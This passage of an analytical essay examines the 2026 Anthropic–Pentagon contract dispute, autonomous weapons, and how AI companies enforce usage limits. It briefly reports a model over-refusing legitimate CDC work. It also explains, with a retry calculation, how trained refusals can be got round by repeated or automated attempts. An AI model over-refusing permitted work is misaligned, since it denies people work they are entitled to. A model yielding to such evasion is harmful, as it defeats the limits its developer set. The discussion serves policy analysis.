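Amodei based that objection on what frontier models could do in February 2026. He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk, and that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment trained troops exercise every day. The department had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability.

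The argument concerns large general-purpose models, not the narrower software that some drones use, which engineers can train and test on images of one type of tank. Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that language models were not ready for autonomous weapons and found it hard to imagine one passing the Pentagon's review. He also said that the Pentagon was not asking for such a weapon, so he considered the dispute "needless".

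Crootof treats Amodei's statement as a contractor's warning that its product is unfit for a particular use. Military suppliers usually have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and the government shields them from liability for defects, so a warning against their own product should be taken seriously. Anthropic's warning deserves slightly less weight than most suppliers' would because, as Dorsey and colleagues note, the company has long marketed itself on safety. The warning was also about the models of the time, and newer models would need new tests.

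One reply is that the law already covers this problem. Suppose a commander knows the drone has trouble with buses and sends it over the town on a school morning, although a crewed aircraft could have done the job more safely. The commander has breached the duty of precaution by not doing everything feasible to verify the targets and by needlessly choosing the more dangerous weapon, whether or not a company's policy excludes that use. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* makes the general point that a war crime committed with AI is still a war crime.

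The reply is strong when the fault is known, civilians are nearby and a better weapon is available, but much weaker if any of those conditions is missing. If nobody tested the drone on buses, the commander may not know about the fault, and the question becomes whether the commander should have known. If there is no safer weapon and enemy armor is about to overrun the town, the same flight might be lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concludes that using an autonomous anti-tank weapon that sometimes confuses tanks with heavy construction vehicles can be legal if the military need is great enough and no more discriminating weapon is available.

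So a weapon can be too unreliable for its maker to endorse and still be lawful to use. Crootof calls this gap a "legal loophole for accidents". A war crime requires a willful act, and neither international nor American law gives the victims of an accidental strike a remedy. Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is right but would add a separate system of compensation, which would also give militaries a reason to prevent accidents.

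The duty of precaution also takes effect late, because it applies to each attack, after engineers have built the model into the weapon and troops have trained with it. The legal review of a new weapon comes earlier, but reviewers do not judge whether the weapon is good enough. An exclusion like Anthropic's applies before anyone builds the weapon, but it has the drawback of ruling out flights over open desert as well as over towns.

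### Who decides what is lawful

Before a strike, the commander decides whether it is lawful, with advice from a military lawyer. For a campaign or program, the decision may go to the department's general counsel or to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. All of these lawyers ultimately answer to the president, and Hegseth has dismissed the top lawyers of two services. No court approves strikes in advance, and judges seldom review them afterwards. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear claims over an American missile attack on a Sudanese medicine factory, ruling that such decisions belong to the elected branches.

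Government lawyers and outside experts can reach opposite conclusions about whether military action is lawful. From September 2025, the US military attacked boats it said were carrying drugs, killing people aboard. The administration maintained that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the strikes were lawful. The UN human rights chief and many specialists in the law of armed conflict said the strikes were unlawful.

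Dorsey and colleagues ask what happens when the military and a company disagree in this way. The January strategy names no arbiter. In practice the department would act on its own interpretation, since it controls the operation and the supplier might never learn of it. A supplier that did find out could protest, or withdraw its model and risk breaching its contract. It could also sue, but the standard disputes clause in federal contracts, which does not apply to every kind of AI agreement, requires a supplier to keep working in the meantime. To settle the case, a judge would also have to rule on whether a military operation was legal, which courts try hard to avoid.

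Schneider asked Horowitz how much the rules would matter under a defense secretary who might ignore them. Horowitz replied that this was a question about whether the Pentagon follows the law, not about AI, and that anyone who believed it did not should refuse to do business with it. That is a good answer for a supplier that suspects bad faith, but it is less useful to one that trusts the department's lawyers and disagrees with them about, say, how much checking of an AI-selected target was feasible.

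The word "lawful" also leaves open which law applies and as of what date. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* argues that national law can conflict with international law, so a use might be lawful under one and not the other. On the date, OpenAI's head of national security said the company meant the law as it stood when it signed, but *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the contracts, argues that contract law does not usually work that way. The date matters more for the department's own policies than for statutes, because the department can change only the policies. A supplier that relied on Directive 3000.09 could lose that protection in the revision Trump ordered in June.

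Explicit limits in a contract do not help much if the Pentagon can set them aside. Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's last offer on these grounds, even though it included some of the company's own language on autonomy, according to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*.

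## The case for leaving the limits to elected officials and commanders

Defenders of the "all lawful purposes" standard can concede that the military sometimes misinterprets the law and still argue that a company should not be the one to prevent those mistakes. In their view, decisions about force belong to people who answer to voters, and a supplier with a veto could fail troops in the middle of an operation. They add that suppliers lack commanders' knowledge of the situation, and that the makers of aircraft and missiles do not choose targets.

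### Accountability to voters

Emil Michael argued to reporters in February that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations under them, and the Pentagon complies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He objected on democratic grounds to a company adding rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed," since nobody elected it to make policy. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that elected leaders and their appointees bear the moral and political responsibility for using force and, unlike private contractors, answer to voters.

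Some people who opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also support this argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, agrees in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that the military must be in charge of how it uses its tools. He asks readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029 and a company such as xAI that refuses to support civil rights enforcement. If companies may set limits on the use of force, they may all do so, whatever their values. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its model help defend an ally.

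The usual reply is that a company may choose its customers. Rozenshtein accepts that Anthropic can keep its limits, that the Pentagon can find another vendor, and that neither may force the other to do business. Leamer praises the Ford Motor Company, which built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review target lists. But in 1940 Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines because most were for Britain, which was already at war. Packard built them instead, and Ford had no say over how Britain used them.

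Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, draws nearly the same line for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He argues that a company may decline the government's business but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends partly on whether the military has an alternative. In February Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), so a refusal to supply it would have worked much like a veto for a while. Other models had taken over by the end of September, so a refusal then would not have had that effect.

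A more serious problem is that voters cannot judge decisions they never hear about. Rules of engagement are often classified, and so are most of the networks on which the military uses these models. Rosen points out that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in private and without congressional oversight. Bloomberg reported that officials plan to hold back the inquiry into the Minab school strike until after an election, which would prevent voters from taking it into account. Even when the facts are public, a voter has to judge a president on these decisions, the economy, immigration and everything else with a single vote.

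Defenders can answer that members of the defense committees see classified material on the public's behalf, and that a company's internal deliberations are no more open than the Pentagon's. This is a good reason not to transfer the decision to Anthropic, whose chief executive voters cannot remove, but it doesn't make the Pentagon's decisions easier to judge.

Michael's appeal to Congress is also weaker than it seems, because Hegseth, not Congress, ordered the "any lawful use" contracts in a memorandum. Rozenshtein notes that Congress had set no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable. In practice, the standard's democratic authority came from the president, acting through an appointee.

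### Why a company is not part of civilian control

Leamer says that a corporate veto would undermine civilian control of the military. "Civilian control" means control by people who hold public authority over the armed forces, so a veto by Amodei would not qualify, even though he is a civilian.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described two forms of civilian control of the military. Under "objective" control, political leaders set the goals, while professional officers decide how to fight and stay out of politics. Under "subjective" control, some civilian group brings the military under its own influence. Huntington preferred objective control. He warned that civilians do not share a single interest, so giving them more power over the military always means giving it to particular civilians. A company that could forbid certain operations would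 be another civilian group with power over the military.

Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), compares civilian leaders to an employer who cannot watch an employee all day. Voters delegate power to elected officials, who delegate the fighting to the military and then have to monitor it and punish disobedience. Feaver holds that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong". A general may advise against a foolish plan but must carry it out if it is lawful, because the public gave the decision to elected officials. On this view, a contractor is another party the government hires and ranks no higher than the military, so Anthropic would not gain authority over autonomous weapons even if its judgment about them were better than Hegseth's.

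However, the right to be wrong binds officers, who have sworn to serve, whereas Anthropic owes the Pentagon only what the law and its contracts require. Feaver's theory explains why a colonel cannot refuse a lawful mission that seems unwise, but not why a company must sell the software for it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act therefore needed some other justification, such as an emergency that only Claude could meet.

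Both theories also depend on conditions that autonomous weapons could weaken. Huntington's needs officers independent enough to give unwelcome professional advice, and Feaver's needs leaders who can find out what the military is doing. Amodei has raised another condition, arguing in a remark quoted by Salon (2026) that the Constitution's protections rely on people in the military who would "disobey illegal orders". Huntington and Feaver were writing about armed forces made up of such people. A president with a large fleet of autonomous weapons would have fuller control over the military than any previous president, and would need fewer people to agree to an unlawful order.

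That is a reason to worry about how much power the weapons would give one official, but it does not make a company a legitimate check on that official. Feaver's theory does leave room for a smaller role, because it includes "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists who alert civilian leaders to problems they would otherwise miss. A supplier could raise such an alarm by warning an inspector general or a congressional committee about a dangerous use, and public officials would still make the decision.

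### A veto in the middle of an operation

The Pentagon's most urgent argument was that company limits could get troops killed. Sean Parnell said the "all lawful purposes" standard would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms, which even barred using Claude to plan strikes. During the negotiations, he said, he tested the terms against possible emergencies, such as a night attack on a base by hundreds of drones, too many for people to shoot down, or a barrage of hypersonic missiles that troops have 90 seconds to stop.

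Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drone swarm, but added, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." His point holds even if Anthropic is right that it never told the Pentagon to call about the missiles. People who list permitted uses in peacetime will leave some out, and an officer who needs one of the missing uses must guess, lose time asking or risk breaching the contract.

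Several suppliers with different limits would make this worse. Peter Wildeford criticizes the Pentagon's conduct but calls its principle defensible, and in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* he warns of a patchwork of private restrictions. If a headquarters plans a mission with five tools from five companies, it can use them together only for purposes that all five companies allow.

Ukraine experienced something close to what Michael feared. In 2022 its forces depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and asked the company to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but he was a company owner deciding whether a government at war could carry out an attack, and he had no obligation to explain himself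 to Ukrainian or American voters.

There is less evidence that Claude ever failed troops in this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. This shows that a model can block legitimate government work by accident. A base under attack could not wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can.

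#### How the courts treated the risk

A federal appeals court accepted a version of the Pentagon's argument in September, when it upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its stated terms.

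A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin had reached the opposite result in the California case, under a different and narrower law. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into its deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The appeals court's ruling somewhat strengthens the Pentagon's position, but the judges were deciding whether officials had enough support for their conclusion, not whether Claude would have failed in combat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

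#### Availability and accuracy

Anthropic's terms had run to 25 pages, but Lin's order records that by the time the talks collapsed, the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and was insisting on only two, both of which it had stated in advance. Michael's two emergencies also involve defense against drones and missiles, the kind of autonomy people object to least, and Anthropic said it already allowed missile defense. Neither emergency shows that troops need a language model that can hunt for people or vehicles without supervision.

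The Pentagon may come to want autonomous weapons, though. About a week after Parnell said it had no interest in them, Michael spoke to Pirate Wires and did not deny that the department wanted them. He pointed to Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, which would have some of its interceptors in orbit. Nobody can station a crew there to approve each shot, and software would have to tell warheads from decoys within seconds.

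A tool can fail troops by being unavailable or by being wrong. Removing company limits makes an AI model more available but not more accurate. An interceptor that never switches off but mistakes an airliner for a missile is not reliable in any useful sense. CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude* cites a person familiar with the February meeting who said Claude could still hallucinate, or make things up.

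The military could also reduce the danger of a mid-operation veto by keeping a second model ready, as it does now, or by writing a contract that requires a supplier to continue service for months after any disagreement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it preferred another vendor. An opinion article on Fox News argues that the government should own its core military algorithms, as it controlled the Manhattan Project. Ownership would end the supplier's leverage, but the government would then have to build and maintain models as good as the ones it now rents. None of these measures would settle a dispute over what a vague exclusion covers, so that part of the Pentagon's complaint remains unanswered.

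### What commanders know and what makers know

Leamer asks why a software engineer in San Francisco should have more say over a mission than "the generals on the ground". A commander may know that a bridge is the enemy's only way out, that a friendly patrol is nearby or that the attack has to happen before dawn. A supplier knows none of this, and the military could not share most of it in time even if it wanted to. A supplier's rule that is sensible in general may therefore forbid the safest option in a particular mission.

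The maker of an AI model has knowledge that the military lacks. In a January email to Michael, which Lin's order quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military's expertise. A missile's buyer sets the specification and fires test rounds for years, whereas the buyer of a general-purpose model gets a product trained mostly for other customers, on data the buyer has not seen. The Air Force's complaint to GAO about how little companies disclose is evidence of this gap in knowledge.

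The maker may know from its own tests, for example, that a model mislabels snow-covered vehicles. A month of studying the terrain would not reveal this to a commander, who might first learn of it when the model labels an ambulance as a troop carrier.

But the maker's knowledge also has limits. Anthropic has never seen most of the classified data on which the military would use Claude, and Lin notes in the order that the company cannot directly see how the department uses the model. A maker that finds a weakness on ordinary photographs cannot be sure how the model will behave on military radar data. Military testers might find that it does better or worse than the maker expects.

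Neither the maker nor the military can judge the risk alone, so it makes sense for the maker to share its test results and for the military to run its own tests. If a maker such as Anthropic withholds approval instead, the commander learns that it objects but not how often the model fails or in what conditions. A commander who has those figures can decide, for example, to use the model in summer and turn it off when it snows.

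Local knowledge is also a weak argument when applied to fully autonomous weapons, the use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The argument is strongest when an officer is watching a target and has to decide immediately, but there may be no officer watching when a fully autonomous weapon attacks. Officials in Washington decide earlier whether to build such a weapon, and they know no more about the valley than Anthropic does.

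### Aircraft, missiles and language models

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys, and that the same should apply to Claude, CBS News reported. Rozenshtein makes the comparison with Lockheed Martin, which does not decide which missions the military may fly with the F-35s it sells them. Leamer extends it to a baker who supplies bread to the mess hall but does not approve the rules of engagement.

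The comparison is persuasive about targets and missions but less accurate about limits in general, because weapons makers state what their products can safely do and nobody regards this as a challenge to the chain of command. A fighter's maker may rate it for turns of up to nine times the force of gravity, and a missile's maker may warn that it becomes unreliable after a certain number of years in storage.

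Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons rested on reliability, so it was partly a warning of this kind. The ban on mass surveillance was different, because Anthropic would presumably object to such surveillance even if Claude did it perfectly. One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to ask whether the limit would lapse if the product passed every test.

Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably reply that the military decides how to apply the limits an aircraft maker supplies. Its own engineers review them and adopt them as orders, and a pilot who exceeds them to escape a missile has not broken a contract with Boeing. Anthropic wanted its limit in the contract, where the military could not override it without the company's agreement. That limit also restricted how the model could be used, rather than describing a property of the model. A closer equivalent to an aircraft's limits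 would be a statement that the model misidentifies a certain share of vehicles at night, which an officer could weigh against the need to act.

Another objection is that Claude, unlike an F-35, can be used for tasks as different as drafting a legal memo and proposing targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the possible military uses of AI keep changing, unlike those of a gun or a jet engine. Boeing knows roughly what it is agreeing to when it agrees to build a bomber, but a company that licenses a general-purpose model for "all lawful purposes" is also agreeing to uses that nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore reasonable for the company to want to restrict some uses in advance. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls usage restrictions on technology "extremely common".

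But the military has long bought general-purpose goods, such as trucks that can carry food or rockets, without such terms. The Pentagon's worry is also stronger for language models, because a restriction on a model that staff use for intelligence, planning and logistics affects far more of the military's work than a restriction on one type of missile. The analogy with arms makers supports keeping companies out of operational decisions, but it does not show that a model is fit for a weapon just because the military may lawfully put it in one.

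### What follows if the argument is sound

If all of these premises hold, a company should not have the final say over how the military uses force. That conclusion rules out some kinds of company influence much more clearly than others.

| What the company does | Does the argument count against it? |
|---|---|
| Declines to sell, when the military has other suppliers | No. The military can still carry out the operation |
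| Discloses test results and states safe operating limits | No. Commanders need the information |
| Asks for a fixed exclusion, which the Pentagon can accept or reject before signing | Partly. The Pentagon has a choice, but the exclusion may be vague or cover an emergency nobody foresaw |
| Requires its approval for individual operations | Yes. The company would be making military decisions |
| Withdraws the model during an operation | Yes. Troops could die because of it |

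Anthropic was asking for a fixed exclusion, but much of the Pentagon's rhetoric was about the arrangements in the last two rows of the table, which Anthropic said it did not want. A fixed exclusion becomes more like those arrangements if the company also gets to interpret it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, identifies who interprets the limits as the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches. Anthropic reportedly sought explicit bans that it could enforce, whereas OpenAI accepted limits tied to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

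The argument also does not justify punishing a company for refusing. In an earlier ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. An analysis in Just Security likewise argues that courts should defer heavily to the military's choice of tools, but that pressing other businesses to cut off a supplier is a legal sanction that needs its own justification.

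It also doesn't follow that command oversight is enough. If the premises are true, public officials have a better claim than companies to decide, but they could still use that authority badly. Similarly, a drug company should not choose which patients a surgeon operates on, but hospitals still need inspectors.

Some premises of this case suggest that more oversight is necessary. If decisions must rest with people who answer to voters, voters or their representatives need some way to learn what those decisions were. If limits should come from laws that Congress has passed, as Michael said, then the Pentagon's internal directives are a weak substitute, because the department can rewrite them itself. Rozenshtein and Tillipman both accept much of the case against company control. Rozenshtein concludes that the questions belong with Congress, and Tillipman concludes that they belong with Congress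 and the courts. Even if Hegseth is right that Anthropic should have no veto over operations, he may be wrong to cut the staff who test weapons before troops receive them.

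## How company usage policies work and what they can enforce

Anthropic submitted evidence in its lawsuit that it could not see what troops were doing with its model or stop them, and the government did not rebut that evidence. In fearing a company veto, the Pentagon assumes that a supplier can do both. Suppliers have other ways to enforce a limit, and OpenAI kept some that Anthropic lacked. How well these work depends mostly on whose computers run the model and whose software sends it requests.

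### The contract term

A usage policy is a promise from a customer, which may be another company rather than the military. The Pentagon used Claude through other firms' platforms, such as Palantir's, and those firms agreed to Anthropic's policy. If an officer using Claude through Palantir had broken the policy, Anthropic's most direct complaint would probably have been against Palantir. But Palantir had little reason to report a violation by the military, an important customer.

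In the California order, Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. Anthropic cannot impose its usual penalties on a user it cannot see. An ordinary customer who breaks its general policy risks a warning, slower service or loss of access, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

The term still has some value without them. Contracting officers and military lawyers read contracts, and most officers who know about a ban will follow it. But the policy then depends on command oversight, because the people who would have to notice and stop a breach work for the military.

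Exceptions cause a separate problem. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits, which he described as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a strict ban will sometimes forbid something that nearly everyone wants, and if only the company can grant an exception, it gains a say in operations even if it didn't seek one.

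### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. The refusal is part of the model, so it can work inside another firm's product or on a sealed network that the developer cannot monitor.

However, the developer has to train these refusals before delivery, without knowing what officers will ask. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic stated that it had made Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, less likely than the public version to refuse requests involving classified documents, threat analysis or military operations. It also stated that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. A model that has been trained neither to do a task nor to refuse it may attempt the task and do it badly.

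Refusals are also easy to get around. A model's refusal depends mainly on the request's text, and a request to rank 40 vehicles by threat looks the same whether an analyst will read the answer or a launcher will act on it. A model can also give different responses to the same prompt. If it refused a forbidden request 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Software could make those attempts automatically.

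The Pentagon has the opposite worry, that a model might refuse a task when troops least expect it. In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Michael objects to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it.

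The department's main protection is testing. According to Lin's order, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real tasks before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. These tests should detect a model that refuses all strike planning, but they could miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare emergency, when it might do the most harm.

### Filters and logs

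A filter is separate software that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's filters can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores would help enforce a limit only if someone with access acted on them or told the company.

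OpenAI, by contrast, says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it retains "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around its models. It runs and updates classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers by type) and expects them to help it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.

If this works as described, OpenAI could change a filter around a model that troops are using and block a request in the middle of an operation. Officials feared that Anthropic had this power, yet the Pentagon made its deal with OpenAI on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's blacklisting.

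Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, and they may also have understood the deal differently. The contract passages that OpenAI published allow "all lawful purposes" and include no clause on the safety stack, so they do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use.

Google appears to have given up much of this control. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* cites a report by The Information that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The filters could still catch accidental misuse, but Google would struggle to keep any filter the Pentagon wanted removed.

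### Where the model runs

A company has the most control over a model on its own servers and the least over one it has handed to someone else. Anthropic had no technical control over Claude after supplying it to the department or a main contractor. According to Lin's order, the company could not read prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

OpenAI agreed to provide its models only through the cloud and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those weapons would need a model on such a device. This is a good argument about a drone that must operate while the enemy jams its radio, because the drone could not reach a distant server.

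The argument is weaker for weapons that stay connected. A launcher on a base could send images to a data center by cable and fire when it received an answer. A model in the cloud could also assign targets to 100 drones whose onboard software only had to steer them to the coordinates. Cloud hosting rules out some designs and slows others down, but it does not guarantee that a person reviews the target.

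In a public statement quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google describes providing access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". The word "including" allows for other infrastructure as well, where Google might see and control less.

Even a company that runs the model on its own servers sees only what the customer's software sends. Suppose a targeting program divides its work into small requests, such as summarizing a report or comparing two photographs. The company might see 40 harmless tasks but not the target list they helped produce.

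### Staff with clearances

Under OpenAI's agreement, engineers with security clearances work with government users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The published contract terms do not give OpenAI's staff the authority to approve sensitive uses, though that phrase could suggest it. The cleared staff are more useful as a source of information. For example, an engineer who helps install a system might notice that it is connected to a launcher.

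Reviewing everyday use would take many more people. Suppose military users send a million prompts a day and a classifier flags one in every thousand. If a cleared reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged prompt, the company needs 10 or 11 reviewers working full days. A reviewer who found a breach could not freely describe it to executives who lack clearances, let alone to the public. It would be safer to report it to cleared colleagues, department officials or an inspector general.

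Anthropic had clearances too. The department permitted it to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, but Anthropic still could not see the department's prompts. A clearance allows someone to receive secret information, but the customer has to share it.

Without that information, a supplier can only ask how its model was used. Michael's reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk included a report that one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Lin ruled that asking probing questions does not make a supplier an adversary. But the appeals court later upheld the blacklisting under another law, so other suppliers may hesitate to ask.

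### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government violated the terms. If the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, ending the contract could cut users off quickly, which is the danger the Pentagon most wants to avoid. A model already on a classified network would keep running until the government or a contractor removed it. The supplier could withhold new versions and technical help, but the effect would take months, and the military could still carry out the next day's strikes.

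The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and Anthropic did not use this period as leverage. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

A supplier also has to learn of a breach before it can end a contract. If it leaves, it loses revenue and whatever influence it had. A supplier is in a stronger position before it begins the work. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Google did not need access to classified logs to enforce that decision, but it could not stop another company from building the swarms.

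### What the four companies offered or accepted

Anthropic and OpenAI have published substantial parts of their terms. Google's contract is classified, and its reported wording comes from The Information. xAI accepted "all lawful uses", and Fortune (2026) describes its terms as similar to those of the other companies that signed. Reports of the deal do not mention any exclusions specific to xAI.

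| | Anthropic (offered, and the Pentagon refused) | OpenAI (accepted) | Google (accepted, as reported) | xAI (accepted, as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight | Model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit beyond the law reported |
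| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance; the condition about human oversight may apply here too | No limit beyond the law reported |
| Who interprets the term | Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce | The Pentagon interprets law and policy; OpenAI controls its own filters | The government makes lawful operational decisions, and Google has no veto | The government, in practice |
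| What the company may do about a breach | Protest, sue or stop supplying new models; it cannot block the use | End the contract; possibly block the use with a filter | Protest; it must also help adjust filters on request | No special remedy reported |

OpenAI's term on weapons adds little to existing policy. It applies only where law, regulation or department policy already "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that has passed senior review could probably use the model without breaching the contract. The contract's next sentence requires rigorous testing, which the directive also requires. OpenAI's public "red line" is broader and rules out any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

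The wording also casts doubt on OpenAI's assurance that later policy changes would not loosen its limits. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the 2023 testing standard would survive a revision, but the sentence on human control refers only to undated "Department policy". If the Pentagon rewrote that policy, it could argue that the limit had changed too.

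The surveillance terms contain a more substantial addition. Much of the original text listed laws that already applied, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for domestic law enforcement. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman announced further language within days, after critics objected to the wording. The new language bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The government can buy some of this data without a warrant, as Amodei had pointed out, so OpenAI obtained a promise that goes beyond following the law. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for dispute over data that officials collect while looking for something else.

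The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. This limit is easier to apply than the others because it depends on who the user is, not on the user's purpose.

Google's reported wording covers more activities than OpenAI's, since it mentions target selection, but it is a weaker obligation because "should not" could express an expectation rather than a duty. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A lawyer might be able to give the clause some force, but would first have to show that the Pentagon's oversight was not "appropriate", and the contract apparently lets the government decide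 what that word means.

PPC Land reported that Anthropic had rejected similar discretion in a Pentagon draft, which Amodei said contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

### What Anthropic's limits allowed

Anthropic's terms were the strictest of the four on autonomous weapons, but they restricted only a small part of what the military does with AI. The company accepted partially autonomous weapons, human-approved target lists, intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

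In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about the missile strike on the school in Minab. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He did not know whether Claude had played any part, but said that its use would not have breached Anthropic's policies. He believed that the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision".

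The Next Web objects that Amodei could not know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how it had used the model. That is a fair criticism of his claim about the strike, but he reads the policy correctly. Anthropic's terms allow Claude to help choose a target that a person then approves, even if the target turns out to be a school.

The policy also doesn't require that approval to meet any standard of quality, such as a minimum time for each target, a second source of intelligence or a recent photograph. An officer who approved 1,000 targets at fourteen seconds each would still comply with Anthropic's terms. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp".

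Anthropic could have written a stricter rule, such as requiring planners to check every target near homes against a recent image. That would have addressed the kind of error that led to the Minab strike more directly than a ban on full autonomy. But Anthropic could not have verified that anyone followed the rule, and the Pentagon could have argued more strongly that a supplier was telling officers how to do their jobs. Amodei avoided that conflict by limiting the exclusions to what he called "high-level usage areas", which leaves the quality of target review to the military.

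### From ranking targets to releasing weapons

Suppose an officer on a classified network can connect a language model to a missile launcher. The officer first asks the model to rank 40 enemy vehicles and then chooses which to attack. Later, the officer sets the launcher to fire at the vehicle the model ranks first unless someone cancels within 30 seconds. Finally, the officer tells the system to release missiles without any review. Assume all three uses comply with the law of armed conflict. The table applies each company's offered or reported terms to these uses.

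| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks targets and the officer chooses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with appropriate oversight | Allowed |
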